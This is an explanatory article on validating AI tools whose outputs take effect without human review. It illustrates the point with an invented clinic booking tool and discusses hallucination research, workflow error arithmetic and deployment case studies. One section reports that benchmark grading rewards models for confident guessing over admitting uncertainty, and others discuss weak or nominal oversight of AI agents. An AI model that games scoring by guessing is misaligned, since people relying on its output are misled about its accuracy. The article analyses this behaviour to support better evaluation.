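# Validating AI tools whose outputs are used without human review

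## What does it mean to use an AI tool's output without human review?

An unreviewed output is an AI output that takes effect before anyone has checked it, whether or not anyone checks it later. AI tools now write letters, sort incoming mail, summarise documents, fill in records and decide which requests to handle first. Many offices have a person read the output before it is used, but others send the letter or change the record without that check.

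Most of the tools at issue contain a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces new text in response to an instruction. These models are fluent and often right, but they also hallucinate, which means that some of their output reads as fact but is false or has no support in the source material. This happens partly because of how developers train and test them. A person who reads the output can catch some of these errors, but reading takes time, and organisations usually buy these tools to save time.

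One invented example will help to keep the discussion concrete. A specialist clinic receives about a thousand referral letters a month from family doctors, and has a tool that handles each letter in six steps:

1. scan the letter and turn the image into text;
2. match the letter to a patient's record;
3. extract the medical facts;
4. set the urgency;
5. book a slot in the clinic's calendar;
6. write to the patient with the date.

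A booking clerk currently compares every letter with the proposed appointment before the booking goes through. The clinic's managers would like to free the clerk for other work. That would change the workflow, which runs from the capture of the input to the action taken on the output and includes the software, the staff and the people who receive the result.

At a clinic where an AI tool makes bookings, "without human review" can describe three different arrangements. The tool's bookings may take effect immediately. A clerk may check a sample of them, often afterward. Or the clerk may still be the official reviewer of every booking but not really check any.

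### Outputs that take effect at once

Apple's notification summaries, which condensed incoming alerts on recent iPhones into a single short message, are a well-documented case. In December 2024, what looked like a BBC alert falsely told some readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The feature had also garbled headlines from Sky News, the New York Times and the Washington Post, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) describes another false alert under the BBC's logo, which announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before the match had taken place.

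No editor had a chance to stop these summaries. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) understood that a small Apple model generated them on the phone. If so, the first person to see each summary was the reader it misled. Readers would also have found the errors hard to notice because the alerts appeared to come from the news organisations' own apps.

The BBC complained in December. Apple promised in January to make the role of AI clearer, and after further criticism it switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps in the iOS 18.3 update, as MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reported on 16 January. Apple later restored the option in a test version of iOS 26, and AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes the accompanying warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original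 headlines. Verify information." The warning leaves the checking to recipients, who see the summary first and would have to open the article to test it, so the output still takes effect without review.

### Checking a sample

Suppose instead that the clerk pulls fifty letters every Friday and compares them with the appointments the tool made that week. This is batch review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts it as a form of oversight, alongside approval beforehand and continuous monitoring, on the grounds that people cannot approve every action once AI agents (systems that carry out chains of actions on their own) take on longer and more complex jobs. It advises organisations to match the amount of intervention to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and to relax approval only as an agent proves reliable.

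By checking a sample, the clinic can estimate how often the tool goes wrong and fix the errors staff find, but this doesn't help patients whose letters weren't sampled. Review can also come too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks for a person's view only after doing something irreversible. On Friday the clerk can still move an appointment that the tool wrongly set for next month, but can't undo the delay if the patient needed to be seen on Wednesday of that week.

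### A reviewer in name only

Nominal review is the hardest arrangement to see from outside. The rules call for a check, but people skip it or treat it as a formality. A clerk who approves two hundred bookings in an hour has an average of eighteen seconds for each, yet the clinic's records will show that all two hundred were reviewed.

A report by KPMG International, which coordinates one of the "big four" professional services networks, is probably an example of AI output used without human review. The report, on how companies use AI agents to serve customers, came out in October 2025. KPMG withdrew it in June 2026, after the company GPTZero had examined its 45 citations (The Irish Times, *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI*). GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reports that only five citations point accurately to real sources, 28 attach a paraphrased title or other false details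 to a real source, and 12 are too vague or flawed to trace.

GPTZero's count deserves some caution, because the company sells detection software and promotes it on the same page, and because a mangled title on a real document is a smaller fault than an invented document. There is better evidence from four organisations the report described. Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways, the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service each told the Financial Times that KPMG's report had misdescribed their use of AI, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

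KPMG had a rule against using AI output without human review. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* quotes a spokesperson saying that the firm expects its people to follow guidelines that include "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG double-checked the report's citations or claims. This has not been confirmed, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) also lists the system involved and the extent of its use as unconfirmed. But a quick look at the sources would have exposed some of the errors. The report said that the Japanese railway company JR East used AI agents, but the 2019 press release it cited does not mention AI, so either nobody opened the press release or somebody did and let the claim stand.

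Other firms have had similar problems. City AM reports that Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report full of errors and that EY withdrew a study of loyalty programmes. The OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) records four more reports with fabricated citations.

For important decisions involving personal data, the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated unless a person, whatever their job title, has played a meaningful part in it. The data protection regulator, the ICO, elaborates on that test in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). As the law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises the draft, the person must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to override it; rubber-stamping does not count. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults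 on draft automated decision making guidance* adds that designing the system does not count either, because designers finish their work before any actual decision arises. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

### How often outputs go straight into action

Nobody has good figures for how many organisations let AI outputs take effect without human review. The closest evidence is about how people design automations. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, an open-source platform where users connect apps and services by linking boxes. Each template lists the boxes and the links between them. The researchers' program started at every box containing a language model and followed the links forward for up to six steps. It looked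 for an action on an outside service, such as sending an email, and recorded what came between the two.

| What stands between the model and an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| Workflow logic only (parsing, validation, branching) | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Human approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| No path to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

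So in about two thirds of the templates the model's output can reach the outside world with no detected human approval on the way. The workflow logic in the largest group is some protection, but of a limited kind. Tang and colleagues describe a template that takes scanned invoices, converts them to text, has a model pull out the vendor and the amounts, and then repairs the formatting, removes duplicates and compares the result with existing records. A malformed amount would probably fail those checks. A well-formed amount that happens to be the wrong one could pass, because the checks do not fully compare the meaning of the output with the original invoice. (That template does send ambiguous cases to a person.)

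These figures describe templates, which cannot show whether anyone runs the automation, what the model wrote or what happened next. Public templates also tend to be tutorials and demonstrations, and a company that adapts one may add an approval step. The detector counted human control only where it found a dedicated approval step or an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval", so it would miss an informal arrangement in which a colleague checks the output. Some outside actions are also not final, a distinction that Tang and colleagues stress. For example, somebody still has to send a reply saved as a Gmail draft.

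Deployed systems look more supervised. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) relays two results from Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 domains: 68% of the systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on human evaluation. "Human evaluation" may mean judging a system's general quality, so the second figure is not the share of outputs that somebody checks. Together with the n8n study, these results suggest that systems without human review are very easy to build, but that many organisations still hesitate to remove the reviewer.

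### What the reviewer was contributing

Suppose that 2% of the clinic tool's bookings are wrong, and that the clerk checks every booking and catches 80% of the wrong ones. (Both figures are invented.) Of 1,000 letters, 20 lead to a wrong booking, of which the clerk stops 16 and misses 4. The residual error rate, the share of outputs that are still wrong when they take effect, is 0.4% with the clerk and 2% without.

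In general, if *e* is the tool's error rate and *c* is the share of errors that somebody catches before they take effect, then

residual error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*).

The same formula covers the other arrangements, which differ only in *c*. For the sample in the table below, the clerk checks one letter in ten and catches 80% of the errors in those letters, so *c* is 8%. For the nominal review, *c* is an assumed 5%.

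| Arrangement | Errors caught before taking effect | Wrong bookings per 1,000 | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk checks every booking | 80% | 4 | 0.4% |
| Clerk checks one in ten beforehand | 8% | 18.4 | 1.84% |
| Clerk approves as a formality | 5% | 19 | 1.9% |
| Clerk checks one in ten afterwards | 0% | 20 | 2% |
| No clerk | 0% | 20 | 2% |

Removing a clerk who catches 80% of the tool's errors multiplies the errors that reach patients by five, and removing one who catches 95% would multiply them by twenty. To remove the clerk who catches 80% without leaving patients worse off, the clinic would need a tool that is wrong in only 0.4% of cases, a fifth of the current tool's error rate.

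If the clerk catches only a fifth of the errors, however, the residual rate with the clerk is 1.6%, and the clinic is paying for a check that achieves little. Reviewers may well miss more errors than their employers assume, so *c* is worth measuring before anyone decides whether to rely on the check or drop it. The formula also ignores differences in severity, counting a booking on the wrong day and a missed emergency as one error each, and it assumes that the clerk never spoils a correct booking.

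### Validation and intended use

If a clerk no longer reviews the tool's output, the clinic needs evidence that the tool is reliable without that review. Validation means showing with evidence that a tool does its stated job well enough in the conditions in which people will use it. The clinic should define "well enough" as a figure, preferably before it sees the results. It should also write down the tool's intended use, which specifies the task, inputs, users, setting and exclusions for which it validates the tool. For example, the intended use might cover typed letters in English from family doctors about adults, for one clinic's calendar, with handwritten letters and letters about children going to the clerk. Good results on typed letters would then not justify using the tool on handwritten ones.

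Whether the clerk is present is one of those conditions. If the tool runs smoothly for a year with the clerk there, that is evidence about the tool and the clerk together, so the clinic can't assume the tool would do as well alone.

The evidence can come from two levels. At the technical level, the clinic measures how well the model and its software perform on defined inputs. For example, it might feed in 500 old letters for which it already knows the right answers, and count how often the tool extracts the correct facts and sets the correct urgency. At the operational level, the clinic measures how well the whole workflow performs with real inputs, users and consequences. It might check whether patients referred by their doctors in March got the right appointment in time, and whether the letter reached them. A crooked scan, an out-of-date address or a calendar that shows a cancelled session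 as free can spoil these results without changing any score on the 500 letters. The managers' proposal to do without the clerk is a claim about what will happen to patients, so a technical score can support it but is not enough to establish it.

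## Why do language models hallucinate, and what do published rates show?

A clinic that wants evidence about its booking tool will probably first look up how often the underlying model hallucinates. Published rates run from about 1% to more than 80%. Some of that spread reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from what researchers counted as an error and what they divided the count by.

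### False, unsupported and missing

Suppose a family doctor writes in a letter that a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and is allergic to penicillin. If the clinic's tool describes warfarin as an antibiotic, it makes a false claim about the world, which researchers call a factuality error. If it records a dose of 5 mg when the letter gives no dose, it makes a faithfulness error, because nothing in the letter supports the claim. This is an error even if the patient happens to take 5 mg. If it leaves out the allergy, it makes an omission, though everything it wrote may be true.

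Researchers disagree about whether omissions are hallucinations. The review *Large language models in healthcare* lists clinically important omissions as a type of hallucination because leaving out a warning about a drug may do as much harm as inventing one. Counting omissions and inventions separately is more useful to people checking for errors, because the two require different checks. If a tool fills in a patient's record from a letter, a clerk can find an invented dose by checking each line of the record against the letter, but has to check each line of the letter against the record to find a missing allergy.

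### Why true training data still leads to false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucination to how developers first train models and how they later test them. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, from which it learns to estimate how likely a given sentence is. False sentences in that text can lead to false output, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model should produce some false statements even if every sentence in the text were true.

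Their proof connects producing statements with judging them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them plausible falsehoods picked at random, which somebody has to sort into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this job, because it gives every statement a probability: call a statement valid if its probability is above a certain threshold, and invalid otherwise. (The threshold is one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods.)

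Now suppose the model sorts badly. Perhaps it accepts falsehoods as valid. Then it gives those falsehoods a relatively high probability, so it will sometimes produce them. Or perhaps it rejects true statements. Then, if its probabilities match the training text overall, a similar share of its own output must consist of statements below the threshold, and most of that output will be false because there are so many more ways to be wrong than right. Either way, poor sorting leads to false output:

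false share of output ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − *δ*

*δ* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at the threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small. The middle term is also small for a fact such as a birthday, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess a birthday that did not appear in its training data. Some other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

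For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the theory predicts that a pretrained model's hallucination rate will be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is based on an estimate by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear once indicates how often a model will face a question whose answer was not in its training text. If it then guesses a birthday at random, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

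This minimum applies to a pretrained model before any further training, and it does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer what it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else. The minimum also doesn't transfer directly to the clinic's tool. A patient's dose may not be in the training text, but it is usually in the letter, and the tool only has to copy it. Hallucination is a greater worry when the letter doesn't give the dose.

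### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. In a preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive this stage because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a guess might be right but a blank always scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the preprint, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

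Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains far more often and makes many fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a developer or buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points away for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, then the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2, but the *Nature* version gives 3.) If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, the expected score for answering is

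*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3,

which is above zero only when *p* is above 75%. An abstention scores zero under both systems.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The clinic could use the same reasoning to decide when its tool should pass a letter to the clerk. If a wrong booking does 19 times as much harm as a correct automatic booking does good, the tool should book only when the booking is more than 95% likely to be right.

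The *Nature* version also tests a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced both wrong and correct answers, so a model with the safeguard looks worse when judged by accuracy alone. Kalai and colleagues find that developers are more likely to gain from adopting the safeguard when the question states how answers are scored.

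It is easy to prove that guessing raises a model's expected score under right-or-wrong grading, but a survey of ten benchmarks and an experiment that the researchers themselves call stylised are not enough to show that this is the main reason hallucinations persist.

Models also make errors that aren't random guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a test on which models repeat common human misconceptions. A model that gives a misconception a 99% chance of being true will state it despite a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, so the penalty works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that the pretrained GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, but they note that further training may weaken that match.

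Several studies cited in the preprint found that giving a model access to documents reduces hallucination, but the incentive to guess remains when the documents lack the answer. The theory is also simplest for single factual questions. It counts a long note as one error whether it contains one false detail or ten, and does not account for how serious those details are.

### Rates for recent models

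Live in the Future, a secondary source, lists results for three models from the first half of 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It reports an accuracy of about 57% for all three, with hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

GPT-5.5's accuracy of 57% and hallucination rate of 86% add up to 143%, so they cannot both be shares of all the questions. The hallucination rate most likely covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. If so, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly (86% of the remaining 43%), Gemini about 22% and Claude about 15%. The site also claims that GPT-5.5 produces 1.51 confident errors for every correct answer, but it gets this figure by dividing 86 by 57. Dividing the shares of all questions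 instead (37 by 57) gives about 0.65.

The three models stay in the same order, so the test may still help someone choose between them. But it doesn't cover models released later in 2026, and because it tests what a model can recall, it has limited relevance to a tool that works from a letter.

A medical test comes closer to the clinic's situation. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested how well six models recommended emergency treatment for strokes, both alone and in a framework that splits the work among several AI agents. On average, the framework lowered the hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%. The software around a model can therefore change its error rate substantially, but a hallucination rate of about one in five is still far too high to use the outputs without review.

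### Sentences, notes and conversations

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower rates. GPT-4 wrote clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, in 18 experiments of 25 notes each. Fifty doctors took part in the checking. Two reviewers checked each note against its transcript and the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product they were testing.

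The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences, a rate of 1.47%. They judged that 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences held relevant information that was missing from the notes, an omission rate of 3.45%. On average, each note had about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinated sentences, a ratio of nine to one. The omission rate is only a little more than twice the hallucination rate because it is a share of transcript sentences, and the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes.

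The researchers classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Hallucinations were more likely to be major than omissions were (44% against 17%). But there were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84) because omissions were much more common overall, so a clinic that tested only for hallucinations would miss most of the major errors.

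A rate per sentence also looks much smaller than the same errors counted per note. The notes averaged about 29 sentences. If each sentence in a 30-sentence note has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and the errors are independent, then the chance that the note contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%.

With the major hallucinations alone, it is about 18%. For a 100-sentence document at the full rate, it is 77%.

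Independence is a strong assumption, however. A rate of 1.47% means an average of 0.44 hallucinated sentences per 30-sentence note, but the share of notes affected depends on how those sentences are spread. It would be 44% if no note had more than one, but only about 15% if they always came in threes. Errors may well cluster, because some consultations are more confusing than others and a drug that a model invents in the patient's history may reappear in the treatment plan. Researchers have to count the affected notes directly to find their true share.

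### Errors cluster

Errors can also be concentrated in particular parts of a document. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested models that extract information from reports on clot-removal operations on stroke patients. Four models had hallucination rates of 23–25%, and about three quarters of all the hallucinations were about which side the blocked vessel was on or which vessel the surgeons had reopened. Someone with limited time could check those two items first.

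An older and better-known example comes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection that includes recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those fabrications were harmful in some way, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts. In one example that Koenecke and colleagues reproduce, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript added that he had killed a number of people.

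The 1% rate is an average, and hallucinations were more common in recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). People who pause a lot, as many people with aphasia do, are therefore at greater risk than the average suggests. An average can also be a poor guide to the accuracy of one person's transcripts. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) reports that Whisper's word error rate averaged 38.4% for people with aphasia, but ranged from 5.1% for one speaker to 102% for another. The rate can pass 100% because invented words count as errors.

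Hallucination rates also depend on whether a study counts short clips or whole conversations. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) examined transcripts of 16 whole conversations and found hallucinations in four of them, or 25%. In one, an interview in which a woman described her mother's death, Whisper inserted a sentence about "my wife, whom I loved so much". A whole conversation offers many more chances for an error than a short clip, so the difference between this 25% and the 1% for short clips does not show that Whisper is worse at Swiss German.

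*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that Whisper repeatedly invents the same phrases, and compiled a list of them so that software can filter them out. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports that a modified version of the model produced no harmful hallucinations on the recordings that had caused trouble for Koenecke's team, although it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted the model's internal signals while it ran, which reduced the share of recordings without speech for which Whisper large-v3 produced text from 86.88% to 27.33%.

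An earlier test of the same unmodified model on audio without speech found a rate of 40.3%. The difference between 40.3% and 86.88% probably arose because the teams chose different recordings.

Replacing Whisper doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested recordings that contained only noise and found that four other recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for between 25% and 36% of the files, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cut hallucinations on speechless audio by more than 80%. It didn't address hallucinations during speech, partly because reviewers can usually recognise them and filter them out, which can't happen when outputs are used without review.

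### Using a published rate for a different tool

Asgari and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 for all the generated notes in their experiments, but changing the instructions and the order of the steps had large effects on the number of errors. Their 1.47% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for the clinic's own tool. The table gives the number of errors in 25 notes for four of the set-ups.

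| Set-up | Hallucinations | Omissions | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured instructions (Experiment 3) | 9 | 138 | 24 |
| Extract a list of facts, then write the note (Experiment 5) | 54 | 235 | 47 |
| Fill in fixed fields (Experiment 6) | 4 | 191 | 61 |
| Fill in fixed fields, with refined instructions (Experiment 11) | 3 | 54 | 0 |

The worst set-up produced 18 times as many hallucinations as the best and accounted for 28% of all the hallucinations in the study. Extracting the facts first made the notes worse in this study, and the clinic's own tool also extracts facts before it sets the urgency. The 1.47% is an average over good and bad designs, so it doesn't describe any product that a clinic could buy.

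Medical summarisation studies report hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such research. It cites a review of 30 studies, of which only two tested their models on data from institutions or populations not used in development. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* found that only two of 11 studies had counted hallucinations or errors. It also cites evidence that models may elaborate on false details in up to 82% of cases when researchers plant those details in the input. A clinic would need to know how often its own letters contain false details before it could use that rate to estimate the effect.

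A published rate is still useful for deciding what to test. Based on the Whisper studies, a clinic that records dictated referrals would include recordings with long silences in its test. The stroke reports suggest checking left and right separately from other details, and the work by Asgari and colleagues shows why a test should count omissions. Comparisons between models can also help a buyer choose one, if the models were given the same test and the test resembles the job.

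To find its own error rate, the clinic would have to run the exact version of the tool it plans to use on its own referral letters and count how many letters contain at least one error that matters. A vendor's figure could replace some of this testing only if the vendor disclosed the model, the instructions, the kind of letters, the definition of an error and the denominator. Even then, a change to the model or instructions could make the figure out of date.

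## Why can an accurate model be part of an unreliable workflow?

Suppose the clinic tests its tool on 500 old letters and it gets nearly all of them right. Those letters were already in the computer as readable text, each filed under the right patient, and the test ended when the model gave its answer. On a working day, letters arrive on paper and have to be converted to text and matched to the right patient, and the model's answer still has to lead to an appointment that the patient keeps.

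### One letter through six steps

A family doctor sends the clinic a two-page letter about Margaret Evans. Something can go wrong at each of the tool's six steps without changing its score on the 500 letters.

The letter has been through an old fax machine, so parts of the scan are too faint to read. None of the 500 test letters had this problem, because staff had to read them to write down the right answers.

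Next, the tool has to match the letter to a record, and the clinic has two patients called Margaret Evans. If the tool picks the wrong one, the facts will go into another woman's record even if the model extracted them all correctly. The test didn't check this step, because each letter came with the right patient number.

The model can only extract facts from the pages it receives. If the scanner pulls two sheets through together, the model summarises the first page accurately but never receives the second, which mentions that Mrs Evans has been coughing up blood.

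If both pages do arrive, the model may correctly classify her as needing an appointment within two weeks and enter "2" in the urgency field. But the calendar software treats that field as a priority code, in which 2 means routine. Anyone who checked the model's output against the right answer would mark it correct.

Even when the code is right, the calendar may have no free slot in the next two weeks. Depending on its settings, the software may book the next free slot, seven weeks away, or drop the request without alerting anyone.

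Finally, the tool writes to Mrs Evans. The letter gives the right date and place but calls the appointment "provisional", so she waits for a confirmation that the clinic never sends. A check for false statements would find none in the letter.

The booking clerk would probably prevent some of these failures, because someone holding the paper letter can see that it has a second page or that the date of birth doesn't match the record. But the clerk never sees how Mrs Evans reads her letter, so the clinic may already have that problem without knowing how common it is.

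### Multiplying six steps

Earlier, the clinic's tool got 2% of its finished bookings wrong. Suppose instead that each of the six steps fails for 2% of letters, and that a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a letter gets through all six steps is then

0.98⁶ ≈ 88.6%.

About 114 of the clinic's 1,000 letters a month would go wrong somewhere in the workflow. For 98% of letters to get through the whole workflow without an error, each step would have to work for about 99.7% of them. Matching the clerk's 0.4% residual error rate from the earlier example would require each step to fail for fewer than 7 letters in 10,000.

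In practice, failures often share a cause. A faint scan can lead the software to the wrong record and also garble the symptoms and the address. Several steps then fail on the same letter, and more of the other letters are processed without error. In the table, every step stays at 98% and only the overlap between failures changes.

| How the failures overlap | Letters with no failure |
|---|---|
| No letter fails at more than one step | 88.0% |
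| Failures are independent | 88.6% |
| 1% of letters fail at every step, and the other failures are independent | 93.1% |
| The same 2% of letters fail at every step | 98.0% |

The total number of failing letters is therefore close to its highest when errors are independent, and lower when they share causes. But shared causes also concentrate the harm. The failing letters may all come from one morning when the network was down, or from one practice with an old fax machine, whose patients then wait longest. Shared causes also make a second check, such as an automated check between steps, less useful, because a check that works from the same faint scan is likely to make the same mistake.

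Later corrections also raise the share of letters that end well. If staff, patients or software notice and repair half of the 114 failures in time, the share rises to 94.3%. But some failures are much easier to notice than others. If the calendar is full, the software can report it and a clerk can find a slot. If the wrong Margaret Evans gets an appointment, she may phone to ask why. If a page is missing, probably nobody will find out until the patient is much sicker. The failures that remain uncorrected will therefore tend to be the ones nobody notices, which are also the most likely to be missing from the clinic's records of what went wrong.

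The 88.6% is only an illustration, since no real tool has six equally reliable and independent steps.

### When people use the model's answers

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that measured how much accuracy can be lost when people use a model. The participants, 1,298 adults in the UK, were given descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home. They had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to an ambulance, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants got help from one of three language models, chosen at random, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and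 trusted websites.

When the researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The transcripts show where the difference arose.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
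| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop came partly from participants leaving out information that the models needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message was incomplete. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

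The second drop came after the model had already given a correct answer. When a model mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of participants' final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose were not much more likely to be correct.

Participants in the control group, who did not use models, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who did. The two groups did about equally well at choosing an action. On their own, the models were less accurate at choosing an action than at naming conditions, getting the action right in only 56.3% of cases, so the result for conditions is the clearer example of an accurate model in an unreliable workflow.

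Tests without human users would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues took 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions from the MedQA dataset and found cases where a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. When they had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

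The participants weren't ill, and a person with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or panic. The three models also date from 2024. Newer ones would probably score higher on medical tests, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether real users would benefit.

During the experiment, the models stopped responding in time, and the problem spread through the researchers' platform to both the GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups, although the two models came through different suppliers. The researchers replaced 98 participants. That was reasonable in a study of how people use chatbots, but the published percentages therefore leave out the outage, and a clinic can't replace the patients whose letters arrive during one.

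The clinic's tool reads letters from doctors, who know which symptoms matter, so the first kind of loss should be smaller there. The second kind is closer to what could go wrong at the tool's last step, when a patient has to act on an accurate letter.

### When the model rejects the input

The faint scan resembles a well-known case in eye screening. Diabetes can cause retinal damage, called diabetic retinopathy, which can lead to blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away for assessment, and results could take ten weeks. Google Health equipped 11 clinics with a system that could give a result in under ten minutes and had been more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

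In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses who used the system. They found that the clinics could not always produce images of the quality the model required. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

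It is sensible for a model to reject a blurred photograph rather than guess, but the patient still needs to be screened. The nurses had to tell patients whose photographs were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Some nurses thought the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, and they lost time trying to retake or edit them. The system also had to upload each photograph, and one nurse said the slow internet had limited them to ten patients in two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

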